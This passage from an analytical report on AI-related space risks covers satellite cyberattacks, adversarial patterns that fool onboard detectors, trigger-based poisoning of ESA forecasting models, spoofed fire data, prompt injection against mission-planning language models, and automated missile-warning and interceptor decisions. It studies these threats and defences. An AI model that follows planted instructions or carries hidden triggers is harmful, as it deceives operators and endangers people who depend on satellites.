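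Recovery is likely to be slow only if the satellites are physically destroyed. GLONASS recovered from bad data within hours, and Galileo within about a week. Replacing wrecked satellites would take far longer. GPS has about 30 satellites, and launching even one that is already built can take two years from the order. In December 2024, the US military did it in less than five months.

The claim that losing satellites would cause other systems to fail has the least support. The US power grid would keep running, at least as utilities operated it in 2019. A GPS outage during planting season would cost US farmers about $15 billion, or roughly 8% of their yearly crop income. This could raise food prices worldwide and hurt poor countries that import grain. It would not by itself cause a famine, because farmers can plant without GPS, though less efficiently, and many still do.

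Richards and colleagues suggest in one sentence that people could be left in "Black Sky" conditions, in which disruption to transport and the internet "may propagate social unrest". They offer no data, model or past case to support it. Power cuts provide a rough test, since losing electricity is more disruptive than losing satellites. New Yorkers looted more than a thousand shops during the 1977 blackout, when the city was in a deep economic crisis, but the much larger blackout of 2003 was mostly peaceful. Unrest is therefore possible, but it seems to depend heavily on conditions before the failure. Both blackouts ended within about two days, so they can't show how people would behave after months without a service.

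Losing the satellites that warn of missile launches could lead to catastrophe much more directly, because it might help start a nuclear war.

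## Hijacked satellites and deceived onboard AI

Satellites can also fail because of deliberate attacks. An outsider can take over a satellite by sending it commands that it accepts as its operator's. Another kind of attack leaves the operator in control but uses false data to deceive the onboard AI into making a wrong decision. Attackers can also use their own AI to find weaknesses or carry out the attack.

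A defence against one of these attacks may do nothing against another. A secret key on the command link, for example, can't protect a satellite whose camera photographs a misleading pattern on the ground. The evidence for these attacks also varies in quality. Attackers have disrupted a satellite service in wartime, but most of what researchers know about deceiving a satellite's AI comes from laboratories.

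### Ways into a satellite

An intruder can try to break into a satellite through the operator's ground network, the radio link, the supply chain or the onboard software.

The ground network is a tempting target because it consists largely of ordinary computers, and the satellite carries out the commands they send. Breaking in by radio takes a suitable transmitter and, if the satellite is well protected, a secret key, because such a satellite ignores any command without a code that only a holder of the key can produce. Not every operator pays for this protection. *Cyber Attacks in Orbit?* (Host, 2026) cites a US government report according to which high costs leave many operators unable to encrypt their communications. In 2008, somebody twice interfered with Terra, a NASA Earth observation satellite, for several minutes. A US congressional commission later reported that the intruder had completed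 every step needed to command Terra but had sent no commands.

A supplier's part could also contain malicious software. *Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar, 2026) tested this in a NASA simulator for small satellites. The researchers added a component that impersonated the satellite's star tracker, and the ground software accepted its false readings as real. An attacker would need detailed knowledge of the satellite's internal messages, but suppliers often receive this so that their parts will work with the satellite. Vanlyssel and colleagues know of no publicly confirmed case in orbit. They cite the precedent of Stuxnet, malware that damaged hundreds of centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant while showing the operators normal readings.

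### What intruders have reached

The best-known attack on a satellite service apparently did not compromise the satellite itself. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders entered the ground network that managed KA-SAT, a broadband satellite serving Europe. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), they got in through a badly configured remote-access device, then sent management commands to a large number of home modems at once. Because the commands were legitimate in form, the modems executed them and overwrote data they needed to connect. Tens of thousands of modems went offline, many within about 45 minutes.

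Viasat found no evidence that the attack had affected the satellite or its supporting ground equipment. Viasat had its own reputation to protect, but a university laboratory and an independent researcher also concluded that the intruders came in through the ground network, according to Aerospace America. Viasat stabilised the network within several days, but five weeks after the attack it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems and was still replacing more. In Germany, operators lost remote control of about 5,800 wind turbines. The European Union blamed Russia for the attack.

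In April 2023, ESA let a team from the defence company Thales attack OPS-SAT, a small satellite on which outside groups could try out experimental software. The team uploaded a program that looked harmless but contained a hidden weakness, and later used that weakness to reach controls normally off limits to experimenters. They replaced a picture from the camera and turned the satellite away from its intended direction.

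Thales (2023) described the exercise as a simulation of attempts "to seize control of OPS-SAT", while ESA says it kept control throughout. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the team controlled some of the satellite's functions but ESA could still reset it. ESA did so afterwards without any damage. The team also had advantages that a criminal would probably lack, including inside information and an identical copy of the satellite to practise on.

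ESA adds that none of its other satellites let outsiders run software on board. That is reassuring about today's satellites, but if orbital data centres let customers upload their own programs, the feature that made OPS-SAT unusual will become common. Builders could reduce the danger by running flight software on a separate computer that customers' programs cannot reach.

### Patterns that fool a camera

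An adversarial input is data that an attacker has crafted to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. Because a neural network adds up its weighted inputs, thousands of changes, each too small to notice, can together change its answer. Attackers can alter the data inside a computer or change the scene so that a working camera takes a misleading picture.

In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, Du, Law and colleagues (2021) studied how changing a scene could deceive a satellite's cloud detector. They built a copy of the detector designed for ESA's PhiSat-1, a satellite that discards cloudy pictures to save transmission time. They then designed a pattern, 2 km on each side, to make clear ground look cloudy to the detector. The detector judged every clear scene in the test set correctly without the pattern, but only 12% to 37% correctly with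 versions of it that ordinary paints could reproduce. The satellite would delete the misjudged pictures before anyone on the ground could see them.

The researchers inserted the pattern digitally and never built one. They also knew every detail of the detector, and a 4-square-kilometre pattern would be hard to hide from other satellites. A simple change, using all 13 bands of light instead of the original 3, removed most of the danger. The 13-band detector still judged 96% of the test scenes correctly, probably because it is harder to fool every band at once.

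A docking spacecraft that misjudges its distance could hit a crewed station. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023) showed that altering the images given to a network that estimates another spacecraft's position and orientation seriously distorted its estimates. A second network, trained to spot altered images, caught about 99% of them in computer-generated scenes and 96% in laboratory photographs. But a spacecraft that rejects an image still doesn't know where its target is, so unless it has another sensor, it has to stop or back away.

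These changes were also digital, and an attacker who can edit images inside a spacecraft's computer may have simpler ways to cause harm. The same objection applies to an emulated attack on a navigation program in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (2024). That attacker had already broken into the ground system and could load an altered program onto the spacecraft, so they could probably have sent harmful commands directly. The main advantage of corrupting the AI instead is that operators might mistake the attack for an ordinary fault.

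### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning corrupts a learned system before it is in use. An attacker adds altered examples to the training data so that the system behaves normally until it encounters a particular pattern, called a trigger. Operators who test the system on ordinary data therefore see nothing wrong.

Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, describe an ESA competition on finding such triggers. The organisers began with a program that forecasts a spacecraft's readings, which they had trained on 14 years of real data from an ESA mission. They then made 45 poisoned versions, each with its own trigger, by altering a thirtieth of the data. If *X* is a stretch of recent readings, *T* is the trigger and *f* is the clean program's forecast, a poisoned program behaves like this:

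- forecast from *X* ≈ *f*(*X*)
- forecast from *X* + *T* ≈ *f*(*X*) + *T*

When the trigger appears in the readings, the program predicts that the same pattern will appear again. If the pattern resembles the start of a fault, the program will keep forecasting faults that don't occur. Kotowski and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, the spacecraft could enter safe mode repeatedly. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023) similarly warns that errors by learned fault detectors could cause needless safe modes or hide real failures.

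The 217 teams in the competition had to reconstruct the triggers. The score measured the average error as a share of each trigger's range, so lower was better.

| Answer | Average error |
|---|---|
| Blank, with every value set to zero | 17.3% |
| Organisers' own method | 15.0% |
| Winning team | 4.4% |

Only half of the teams beat the blank answer. The teams also had help that a real inspector might not have: they knew how long the triggers were and how the poisoned programs would respond, and they had the clean program for comparison. The winner's result shows that a good search can recover a trigger fairly accurately under these conditions, but not that an inspector could clear a program from an unknown supplier.

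Poisoning would be most dangerous if an operator used the same program on a whole constellation, because one trigger could then put many satellites into safe mode at once. Spacecraft forecasting programs need regular retraining as equipment ages and missions change, which gives an attacker repeated chances to tamper with the training data.

### False fires from real satellites

An attacker can also falsify the data a satellite sends to Earth without interfering with the satellite itself. In *Firefly*, Salkield, Köhler and colleagues (2023) studied a NASA service that sends fire warnings to users in more than 160 countries. The service relies partly on the satellites Terra and Aqua, whose transmissions carry no code to prove where they came from.

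Salkield and colleagues ran a copy of NASA's processing software in their laboratory and fed it altered data. The software reported false fires, missed real ones, and crashed when given badly formed data. They estimate that the radio equipment for such an attack would cost less than $1,000, but they did not test the attack on a real receiving dish.

In *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis*, Weber and Franke cite Firefly as an attack on AI in space and write that its researchers sent altered data to a ground station. That overstates the result, because the researchers sent nothing over the air. The fire detector also runs on the ground and follows written rules rather than learned ones. The study is still relevant to AI, because a learned detector would receive the same false data. An attacker who hid a fire could delay an evacuation, although people nearby, aircraft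 or other satellites might still report it.

Weber and Franke work for Telespazio Germany, a space-services company. They combined eight sources of threat, from state-backed hackers to honest mistakes, with six uses of AI in space missions, and identified 16 risks and 22 controls. They didn't run experiments or estimate probabilities, so their analysis can't show which risk is largest. They list compromised insiders as a likely source of 11 of the 16 risks. They reason that recruiting an employee, or exploiting an employee's mistake, is often easier than breaking in from outside.

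Prompt injection, one of the risks Weber and Franke described in 2024, has probably grown since then. An attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Weber and Franke were mainly concerned about chatbots on space agencies' websites, where the likely harm is embarrassment. A language model that plans spacecraft operations could do more damage if somebody planted instructions in a maintenance report. They propose having a person check the model's suggestions. NASA's engineers did this for Perseverance's drives, but people could not do it for a constellation that used such a model for thousands of decisions a day.

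### AI as the attacker

AI could help an attacker read technical manuals, search code for flaws and write programs that exploit them. Kaczmarek (2025), in *AI cybersecurity*, warns that AI-written malware could change its behaviour to avoid detection and disrupt the AI on spacecraft. He gives no example of such an attack, so the warning is still conjecture for satellites.

AI would probably help attackers most against ground networks. Office computers and remote-access devices are common, so an AI system can learn about them from many public examples and practise on copies. Satellite hardware varies more and is harder to obtain. The Thales team benefited from a replica of OPS-SAT, and an AI system without one would have to guess how the satellite would react. Public simulators reduce the guesswork for satellites that use widely shared flight software.

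Attackers may not need advanced AI. Host cites a 2024 GAO finding that ready-made hacking tools already let people with modest skills compromise some space systems. AI could increase the number of capable attackers and let each one try more targets. It could also shorten the time between entry and damage, leaving operators less time to notice an intruder.

### Could one intruder cause a catastrophe?

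Kaczmarek argues that a hijacked autonomous spacecraft could deliberately hit others, and could act before controllers are able to stop it. To do this on a large scale, an intruder would have to:

1. get into a system that can command satellites;
2. gain control of many satellites, not just one;
3. override safe mode and the limits built into the flight software;
4. keep control long enough to do lasting damage.

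Attackers could plausibly break into satellite systems. Intruders got into the management network of the KA-SAT satellite, and someone came within one step of commanding NASA's Terra satellite. Host reports that many space incidents remain classified or undocumented, so there may be other cases.

The Viasat attack also gives some support to the claim that an attacker could command many satellites at once. One group sent a destructive command to tens of thousands of devices at once because a single network managed them all. A constellation's control centre can similarly send commands to many satellites. If each satellite had its own key, a thief who stole one key could command only that satellite, but an intruder inside a control centre that holds all the keys could still command the rest. However, the devices in the Viasat attack were modems, and no public case shows an outsider commanding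 even a dozen satellites.

There is much less evidence that an intruder could defeat the satellites' own protections. The Thales team could turn OPS-SAT, but its changes existed only in temporary memory, and a reset erased them. Engineers can also store a basic recovery program in memory that no radio command can alter. But operators sometimes need to override automatic protection themselves. Hitomi's safe mode destroyed the satellite, and a mission with no way to interrupt a faulty response could lose its spacecraft the same way. An intruder with the operator's full authority might be able to use the same override.

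How long the intruder could keep control depends largely on whether the operator can still access the satellites. Viasat regained a stable network within days, but it had to send customers new modems, and parts on a satellite can't be replaced that way. An intruder who changed the satellites' keys might lock the operator out for much longer.

Suppose, despite these obstacles, that somebody gained full control of Starlink. The intruder could try to turn the roughly 1,140 close passes that its satellites dodge each day into collisions. In the formula for collision risk, perfect aim means a predicted miss distance of zero, which leaves:

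*P* = *A*/(2π*σ*²) = 300/(2π × 100²) ≈ 1 in 210

This estimate uses the earlier example's cross-section of 300 square metres and prediction error of 100 metres. If nobody dodged, 1,140 such passes would produce about five collisions a day, compared with one every 2.5 days on the CRASH Clock. The estimate is too high where the other object is small debris, and other operators would try to move out of the way. It could be too low if position data were better. Either way, a deliberate attack could do damage much faster than a loss of control, and operators would have hours to respond instead of days.

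Such an attack could make some low orbits too dangerous to use for years. A single hit on a crewed station could also kill everyone aboard. But losing the services that satellites in low orbit provide would be unlikely to kill millions of people unless a government mistook the attack for the start of a war.

### Making an attack harder

The most useful defences limit how much one intruder can do. An operator can require two people in separate places to approve any command to the whole constellation, and can configure satellites to accept major updates only in small batches. Viasat's attackers would have done far less damage if the network had blocked changes to more than a few hundred modems at a time. These limits also slow the operator down when it needs to fix a dangerous flaw in every satellite quickly.

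Independent checks can help detect false data. Terra and Aqua broadcast to many receiving stations, so NASA could compare what several of them received, and Salkield and colleagues point out that an attacker would then have to deceive each station separately. For components that might report false readings, Vanlyssel and colleagues recommend codes that prove which component sent a message, along with software that watches for odd behaviour. Both use some of a small satellite's limited power and computing. Weber and Franke suggest storing digital fingerprints of training data separately from the data, so that engineers can detect tampering before they train a model. This doesn't help if the data was poisoned before the engineers recorded the fingerprints.

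Defenders can also use AI to find flaws first. They have the source code, can search it before launch and can fix what they find, while an outsider may have to work from fragments. But removing only some of the flaws may help less than expected. Suppose, for illustration, that a satellite's software has 50 serious flaws and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each one. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. If the defenders remove 45 of the flaws, the chance is still about 41%.

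Satellites already in orbit are the hardest to protect this way. Kaczmarek notes that many stay in service for more than 15 years, with limited computing power and slow links for updates. If AI finds a flaw in software that many of them share, every operator will need to send a fix before attackers find the same flaw, and a satellite that can't accept the fix will stay vulnerable for as long as it operates.

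## Military AI in orbit: false alarms, automated firing and attacks on satellites

A failure in orbit could kill millions of people within hours if it led a government to use nuclear weapons. One warhead exploding over a major US city could kill a million people, according to the American Physical Society's report *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). Software in space could contribute to a nuclear war by reporting an attack that isn't happening, by firing before anyone has checked the target, or by making an accident look like an enemy attack.

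Satellites have given a false warning of nuclear attack. Weapons designed to fire at missiles automatically from orbit exist only as prototypes. The full path from an AI error in space to nuclear war is conjecture, although some of its steps have precedents.

### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Warning satellites detect the heat of missile engines. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. His computers rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations with the United States were unusually bad, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier and killed all 269 people aboard.

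Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radars had detected nothing. He later said he had been only about half sure. Soviet investigators concluded that sunlight had reflected off high clouds at an angle that made it look like engine exhaust. The system's designers had chosen orbits that normally kept such reflections out of view, but that night the Sun, the clouds and a satellite happened to line up.

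Petrov's case shows that a warning system can report a false attack with high confidence in conditions its designers thought they had excluded, and that a person can correct the error using knowledge the system lacks. Petrov doubted that a real attack would consist of only five missiles, a check nobody had programmed into the computers. The case doesn't show that the world was minutes from war, because Petrov had no power to launch anything and his superiors could have waited for the radars to confirm or contradict the satellites.

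A US false alarm in November 1979 began when somebody ran a training program on a live system. Screens at several command posts showed a huge Soviet attack. Officers checked the warning satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles, and stood down within minutes.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

Even a very accurate sensor will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are much rarer than harmless events that resemble them. Suppose that warning satellites see 1,000 ambiguous heat events a year, such as fires, reflections and rocket launches, and mistake one in 1,000 for an attack. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year and that the satellites would never miss one. (These numbers are invented, because governments keep the real ones secret.) If *A* is the expected number of attacks a year and *F* the number of false alarms, then:

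chance that an alarm is real = *A*/(*A* + *F*) = 0.001/(0.001 + 1) ≈ 0.1%

The satellites judge 99.9% of harmless events correctly, yet 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false.

A second sensor makes warnings much more reliable if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If a radar also misjudges one harmless event in 1,000, but for unrelated reasons, both sensors would be wrong about the same event only once in a million events, or once in 1,000 years. A double alarm would then have a 50% chance of being real, 500 times the chance for a single alarm. This is why the United States tries to confirm satellite warnings by radar. Sunlight on a cloud can set off a heat sensor, but it doesn't produce a radar echo.

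The benefit shrinks quickly if the two sensors tend to make the same mistakes.

| How often the second sensor repeats a mistake by the first | False double alarms | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 (independent) | One in 1,000 years | 50% |
| 1 time in 100 | One in 100 years | 9% |
| 1 time in 10 | One in 10 years | 1% |
| Every time | One a year | 0.1% |

AI could cause this loss of independence even if the sensors didn't change. A military might use one learned model to interpret both the heat images and the radar tracks, or buy two models trained on the same data. Shared data is especially likely because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack. Developers would have to train on missile tests and simulations, and two suppliers could easily end up with the same simulations. If those left out some rare pattern, both models might misread it in the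 same way, and the officers on duty would see two confirmations that weren't independent.

No government has said that it uses a shared model like this for nuclear warning, so the danger is hypothetical. A fairly clear remedy is to analyze each sensor's data separately and let people see the raw readings. But requiring two sensors to agree makes missed attacks more likely. If each would miss 1% of real attacks, a rule that both must raise the alarm would miss about 2%, and military planners care about missed attacks at least as much as false alarms.

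The example also treats the chance of attack as constant, but it rises in a crisis. If leaders thought there was a 1% chance of attack in the coming week, a single alarm that week would have about a 34% chance of being real, with the same sensors. The alarm would look far more believable even if their fear were mistaken. Petrov's alarm was dangerous partly because it came in a month when an American attack seemed more plausible than usual.

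### Why interceptors in orbit leave little time for people

A false warning still leaves leaders some minutes to think, because a long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. But a weapon designed to hit that missile soon after launch would have to fire within about a minute.

An early shot is attractive because the missile is still a single, bright target. During its boost phase, while its engines burn, it hasn't yet released its warheads or any decoys. This phase lasts only three to five minutes for current long-range missiles, and interceptors on land or at sea are often too far away to reach the missile in that time. Interceptors in orbit can pass directly over the launch site, but each is in range only briefly, so a defender needs hundreds or thousands of them to have one in range at all times.

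The American Physical Society calculated how long an interceptor would have to reach each of two North Korean missiles. Satellites would detect the liquid-fueled Hwasong-15 about 45 seconds after launch, once it had climbed high enough to be seen clearly, and calculating its path would take another 20 seconds. An interceptor fired at 65 seconds would have to hit the missile by 285 seconds, which leaves 220 seconds of flight. The solid-fueled Hwasong-18 accelerates faster. An interceptor could be fired at 45 seconds and would have to hit the missile by 165 seconds, which leaves 120 seconds.

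Any time that a person spends deciding comes out of the interceptor's flight. The study assumes a final speed of 4 km a second, which the interceptor takes about 40 seconds to reach. During those 40 seconds it covers half the distance it would at full speed, so if it flies for *t* seconds its reach is roughly:

reach = 4 × (*t* − 20) km

An interceptor's reach against the liquid-fuel missile is about 800 km if it fires at once and 680 km if somebody takes 30 seconds to decide. The same delay cuts its reach against the solid-fuel missile from 400 km to 280 km. The area an interceptor covers is proportional to the square of its reach, so a defender who allows for the delay would need about 38% more interceptors against the liquid-fuel missile and about twice as many against the solid-fuel one. The physicists' fuller calculation gives similar results.

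| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed with no time to decide | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuel | 400 | 500 |
| 4 liquid-fuel | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 liquid-fuel | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuel | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuel | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These numbers are optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that every interceptor works, the enemy uses no countermeasures, and the system doesn't have to protect Alaska or the northernmost cities of the other states.

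The table shows why this kind of defence creates pressure to let machines decide, even if nobody wants that. The American Physical Society estimates that a system of 5,500 interceptors would cost $100–180 billion. At that rate, the 1,500 extra interceptors needed to give a person half a minute to decide during an attack by ten liquid-fuel missiles would cost about $27–49 billion. Cheap commercial launches could greatly reduce this cost, but a government short of money would still be tempted to avoid it by removing the person from the decision.

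Some planners want interceptors to fire even sooner. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) modelled interceptors that fire 15, 30 or 45 seconds after a missile's launch. They believe the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of policies for the US Congress, assumed about 15 seconds in its estimate, although the CBO doesn't give a figure. They write that 15 seconds would leave "functionally no decision time". The missile might still be below the clouds, and the system would have almost no information about where the missile was heading. They warn that such a system could attack peaceful space launches and sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments briefly into space.

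In January 1995, a sounding rocket launched from Norway caused a false alarm when Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from a US submarine. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose staff activated the case he would use to authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes the rocket's path showed that it wasn't heading for Russia, but an interceptor that fires after 15 seconds would launch before that kind of evidence was available.

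An enemy could also exploit automatic firing. Stein and colleagues suggest that China might regularly launch cheap rockets whose exhaust resembles a real missile's, to make the system waste its interceptors. A more cautious program would waste fewer, but a real missile would be more likely to get past it.

A mistaken interception would be much less serious than a mistaken nuclear launch. It would destroy one rocket, and perhaps its crew, and infuriate the rocket's owner, but the owner would have no reason to think that warheads were on the way. Governments and companies usually announce launches in advance, so the software could carry a list of expected ones. Operators could also turn on automatic firing only in a crisis, so a person would have approved the mode, though not each shot. This would prevent most accidents, but the system would still be firing by itself when a mistake was most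 likely to look deliberate.

Machine learning might ease the problem. The American Physical Society says it could help estimate a missile's path sooner, but that nobody has measured by how much. If software saved 15 seconds, a government could give a human decision-maker more time or buy fewer interceptors. The software would work equally well for both, so the choice would depend on the government's budget and orders.

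### How far Golden Dome has got

President Trump ordered work on Golden Dome, a missile shield for the whole United States, in January 2025. The order asked for interceptors in orbit. None was operational in August 2026, and the government had not published a design, according to *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system able to stop ten missiles launched at almost the same time would need about 7,800 interceptor satellites. That system would not stop a large Russian or Chinese attack.

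The Space Force has awarded 12 companies $3.2 billion to build prototype interceptors, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*. SpaceX and Northrop Grumman had completed ground tests by August 2026 (Mullick, 2026, *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*). Flight tests should begin in 2027, and a test in 2029 should show whether an interceptor can detect and destroy a missile in flight. The Space Force could start buying working systems in 2030. Programmes like this often run late, so these are probably the earliest plausible dates.

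The most public sign of automation so far is a laser test that the Pentagon announced on 24 June 2026. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth said the system had autonomously found, targeted and defeated several drones and cruise missiles. He was describing a machine doing the job it was built for, although the headline of OKDiario's *The U.S. just ran the first test of its Golden Dome shield* (2026) refers to the laser doing something that no operator ordered. The Pentagon did not immediately say where the test took place, what kind of laser it used or how many targets there were. The test provides little evidence of how such a system would perform in orbit, where interceptors would have to hit a much faster target from hundreds of kilometres away.

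Experts also doubt that the orbital part can work. Two former officials, including Michael Griffin, who held a senior Pentagon research post under Trump, questioned whether it was physically possible in Defense Daily's *Boost-Phase Missile Defense From Space Almost Impossible, Former Trump Officials Say*. Stein and colleagues think that interceptors could work against some missiles but would be a poor purchase, because an enemy can shorten a missile's burn time by giving up a little payload. The United States would need over 5,000 interceptors in orbit to defend against a handful of missiles that burned for only 100 seconds, even if its system fired after 30 seconds.

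Supporters answer that no single layer has to be perfect. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* presents Golden Dome as a way to protect Americans from attack and describes an earlier plan, from the 1980s, in which each of several layers would have had a chance to shoot. If later layers could catch what the orbital one missed, commanders could let a doubtful target go. This is a reasonable argument for slower firing, but it depends on the later layers working. The American Physical Society judges that the capability of US defences against long-range missiles is low and will probably still be low in 15 years.

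If the interceptors worked, they would also be weapons against satellites. Hitting a satellite, whose path is predictable days ahead, should be easier than hitting an accelerating missile within minutes. Russia and China would have to plan for that use, whatever the United States said about its intentions.

### Weapons already in orbit

On 14 September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that the US Space Force had "on-orbit space control weapons". *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (Albon, 2026) calls this statement the Pentagon's most direct acknowledgement so far that it operates offensive systems in space. Meink did not say what the weapons were or how they worked. He also left open whether they could attack targets on Earth, according to *US says it has weapons in orbit* (Hindustan Times).

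According to Airforce Technology's *China warns of space war after US confirms on-orbit weapons* (2026), a Space Force spokesperson defined "space control" to include disrupting, degrading and even destroying an enemy's capabilities, by physical force or other means. The term therefore covers both jamming a satellite's radio link, which does the satellite no lasting harm, and ramming the satellite, which scatters debris. Meink gave no details about the weapons, so it is unclear from the announcement whether they involve AI.

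China urged the United States to stop its military build-up in space, and Russia called for space to be free of all weapons. But both have tested missiles that can destroy satellites, as have India and the United States. In its 2026 report, the Secure World Foundation, a US non-profit, tracks five kinds of capability for attacking space systems across 13 countries.

Two of the missile tests show that debris stays in orbit longer when the satellite is hit at a greater height. In January 2007, China hit its old weather satellite Fengyun-1C about 860 km up. Radars eventually catalogued more than 3,000 pieces, and most of them were still in orbit well over a decade later. In November 2021, Russia destroyed its own satellite Cosmos 1408 at about 480 km, creating more than 1,500 tracked pieces. At this lower height, air drag removed most of the debris within a few years. After the test, the seven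 people on the International Space Station had to shelter in their docked spacecraft. AMAC's *US Admits Weapons in Orbit*, an opinion piece from a US advocacy group, points out that two of them were Russian cosmonauts.

Each of those tests destroyed only one satellite. Radars tracked about 40,000 objects of all kinds in orbit in 2025, and ten hits like the Chinese one would add more than 30,000 tracked pieces. A war could therefore create enough debris within days to start a Kessler cascade. This could happen without AI, but AI could let a military choose and strike many targets before commanders could consider the debris the strikes would create.

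### Data centres as targets

Orbital data centres would give an enemy more targets. Doyle and Pashankar (2026), in *Orbital data centres risk military attacks as AI drives computing demand*, note that countries at war already attack data centres on the ground. Iranian air strikes targeted some in West Asia, and Ukrainian attacks destroyed several in Russia. A data centre in orbit would be harder to protect than a building, which a government can bury or guard, because a satellite follows a predictable path in full view.

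Whether an orbital data centre is a military target depends on what it does. Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks launches and debris, told Doyle and Pashankar that data centres handling the targeting for missile defence would be "very much military targets". The same satellite might be doing civilian work at the same time, such as answering a student's question. An enemy could not tell from outside which work it was doing, and its owner might struggle to prove that it had never done military work.

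Philip Johnston, who runs the data-centre company Starcloud, takes the opposite view. He argues that satellites would be safer than buildings on the ground, because computing would be spread over so many of them that destroying a few would achieve little. This argument is good against attacks with single missiles, but the more satellites a constellation has, the more an enemy gains from a weapon that disables many at once, such as a cyberattack or a nuclear explosion in orbit. US officials have said that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for low Earth orbit. In 1962, a US nuclear test 400 km above the Pacific left a belt of radiation that damaged several satellites over the following months, when very few were in orbit.

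Debris from an attack would also harm satellites that were not the target. Data centres would probably share their sunlit orbits with many imaging satellites, and China's 2007 anti-satellite test took place at an altitude within the range SpaceX plans for Starmind. A major space power might hold back from such an attack because it would lose its own satellites, but Doyle and Pashankar point out that a country with little in orbit has less reason to do so.

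### From a failed satellite to a nuclear war

The argument that military AI in space could lead to nuclear war has four premises: machines will speed up decisions, acts in space are hard to interpret, nuclear and conventional forces share satellites, and a government that thinks it is under attack may retaliate. For example, two nuclear powers might already be fighting a conventional war when a warning satellite stops responding and software on the ground reports a probable attack. Commanders would fear that the enemy was blinding them before a nuclear strike, and they would have a few minutes to respond.

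The claim about speed has good support for boost-phase interception, where the physics allows about two to four minutes of flight. It is weaker elsewhere, since a satellite's owner can often spend hours finding out why it went silent. The pressure to act quickly comes mostly from the fear of losing other satellites first. General Stephen Whiting, who leads US Space Command, expects enemies to attack American satellites early in a conflict, and a rival with the same expectation would have a reason to strike even earlier. If both sides used software that recommended an immediate response, there might be no time for either to notice that the other's action was defensive.

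A satellite can fail for many innocent reasons, and the cause can be hard to find. After six months, NASA still did not know why it had lost MAVEN. Commanders in a war would have only minutes to work out why a satellite had failed. Learned control systems could also make intentions harder to judge, because an operator might be unable to explain why its satellite had drifted toward a rival's. Secret weapons add to the uncertainty, and after Meink's announcement, China and Russia may suspect any American satellite that comes close.

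The satellites that would warn the United States of a nuclear attack also detect the shorter-range missiles used in conventional wars. An enemy might attack these satellites only to get its conventional missiles through, but the United States could take the attack as preparation for a nuclear one. Strategists call this overlap between nuclear and conventional forces entanglement. If commercial computing satellites processed warning data, the entanglement would extend to companies whose other customers had nothing to do with the war.

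Retaliation is the most uncertain step, though official policy allows for it. Under the US nuclear policy of 2018, a non-nuclear attack on warning or command systems could count as an extreme circumstance justifying a nuclear response. Russia's policy of 2020 included attacks that would disrupt its nuclear forces' ability to respond among the grounds for using nuclear weapons. But governments write such policies partly to frighten others, and their responses in practice have been much milder. The European response to the KA-SAT attack, for example, was to condemn it and blame Russia. Countries also regularly jam satellite navigation without anyone threatening nuclear war. None of these attacks affected nuclear warning satellites, though, so they don't show how a government would react to losing those.

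Missile warning systems have existed for about 65 years without a false alarm leading to a nuclear launch, but this record is only limited reassurance. If the risk had been the same every year, the record would rule out only a yearly risk above about 4.5%, with 95% confidence. The true risk is probably far lower, because each false alarm had to pass several checks before anyone could launch, but nobody has a reliable figure for it or for how much AI in space would add. The most plausible danger is an error during an existing war between nuclear powers, since in peacetime officials who lost contact with a satellite would be more likely to make phone calls.

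### Better sensors, human control and deterrence

AI could make false alarms rarer. A program trained on many thousands of reflections, fires and rocket launches might have recognised the sunlit clouds that caused Petrov's false alarm, and a network of warning satellites at different heights and angles would have observed them from several directions. If better software cut false alarms in the earlier example from one a year to one in 100 years, the chance that a single alarm was real would rise from 0.1% to 9%. Leaders might then trust alarms more and check them less, even though about ten in eleven would still be false.

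Governments have also promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over every action critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This agreement covers less, because it leaves out the information that reaches the decision-maker. Russia has made neither commitment. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, called Perimeter, to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders, though it is thought to have left the last step to officers in a bunker. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

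These promises are political statements, and no inspections verify them. They also don't cover interceptors or anti-satellite weapons, which could act automatically even if a person controlled every nuclear missile. That person would then have to decide whether to launch after automated weapons had already changed the situation.

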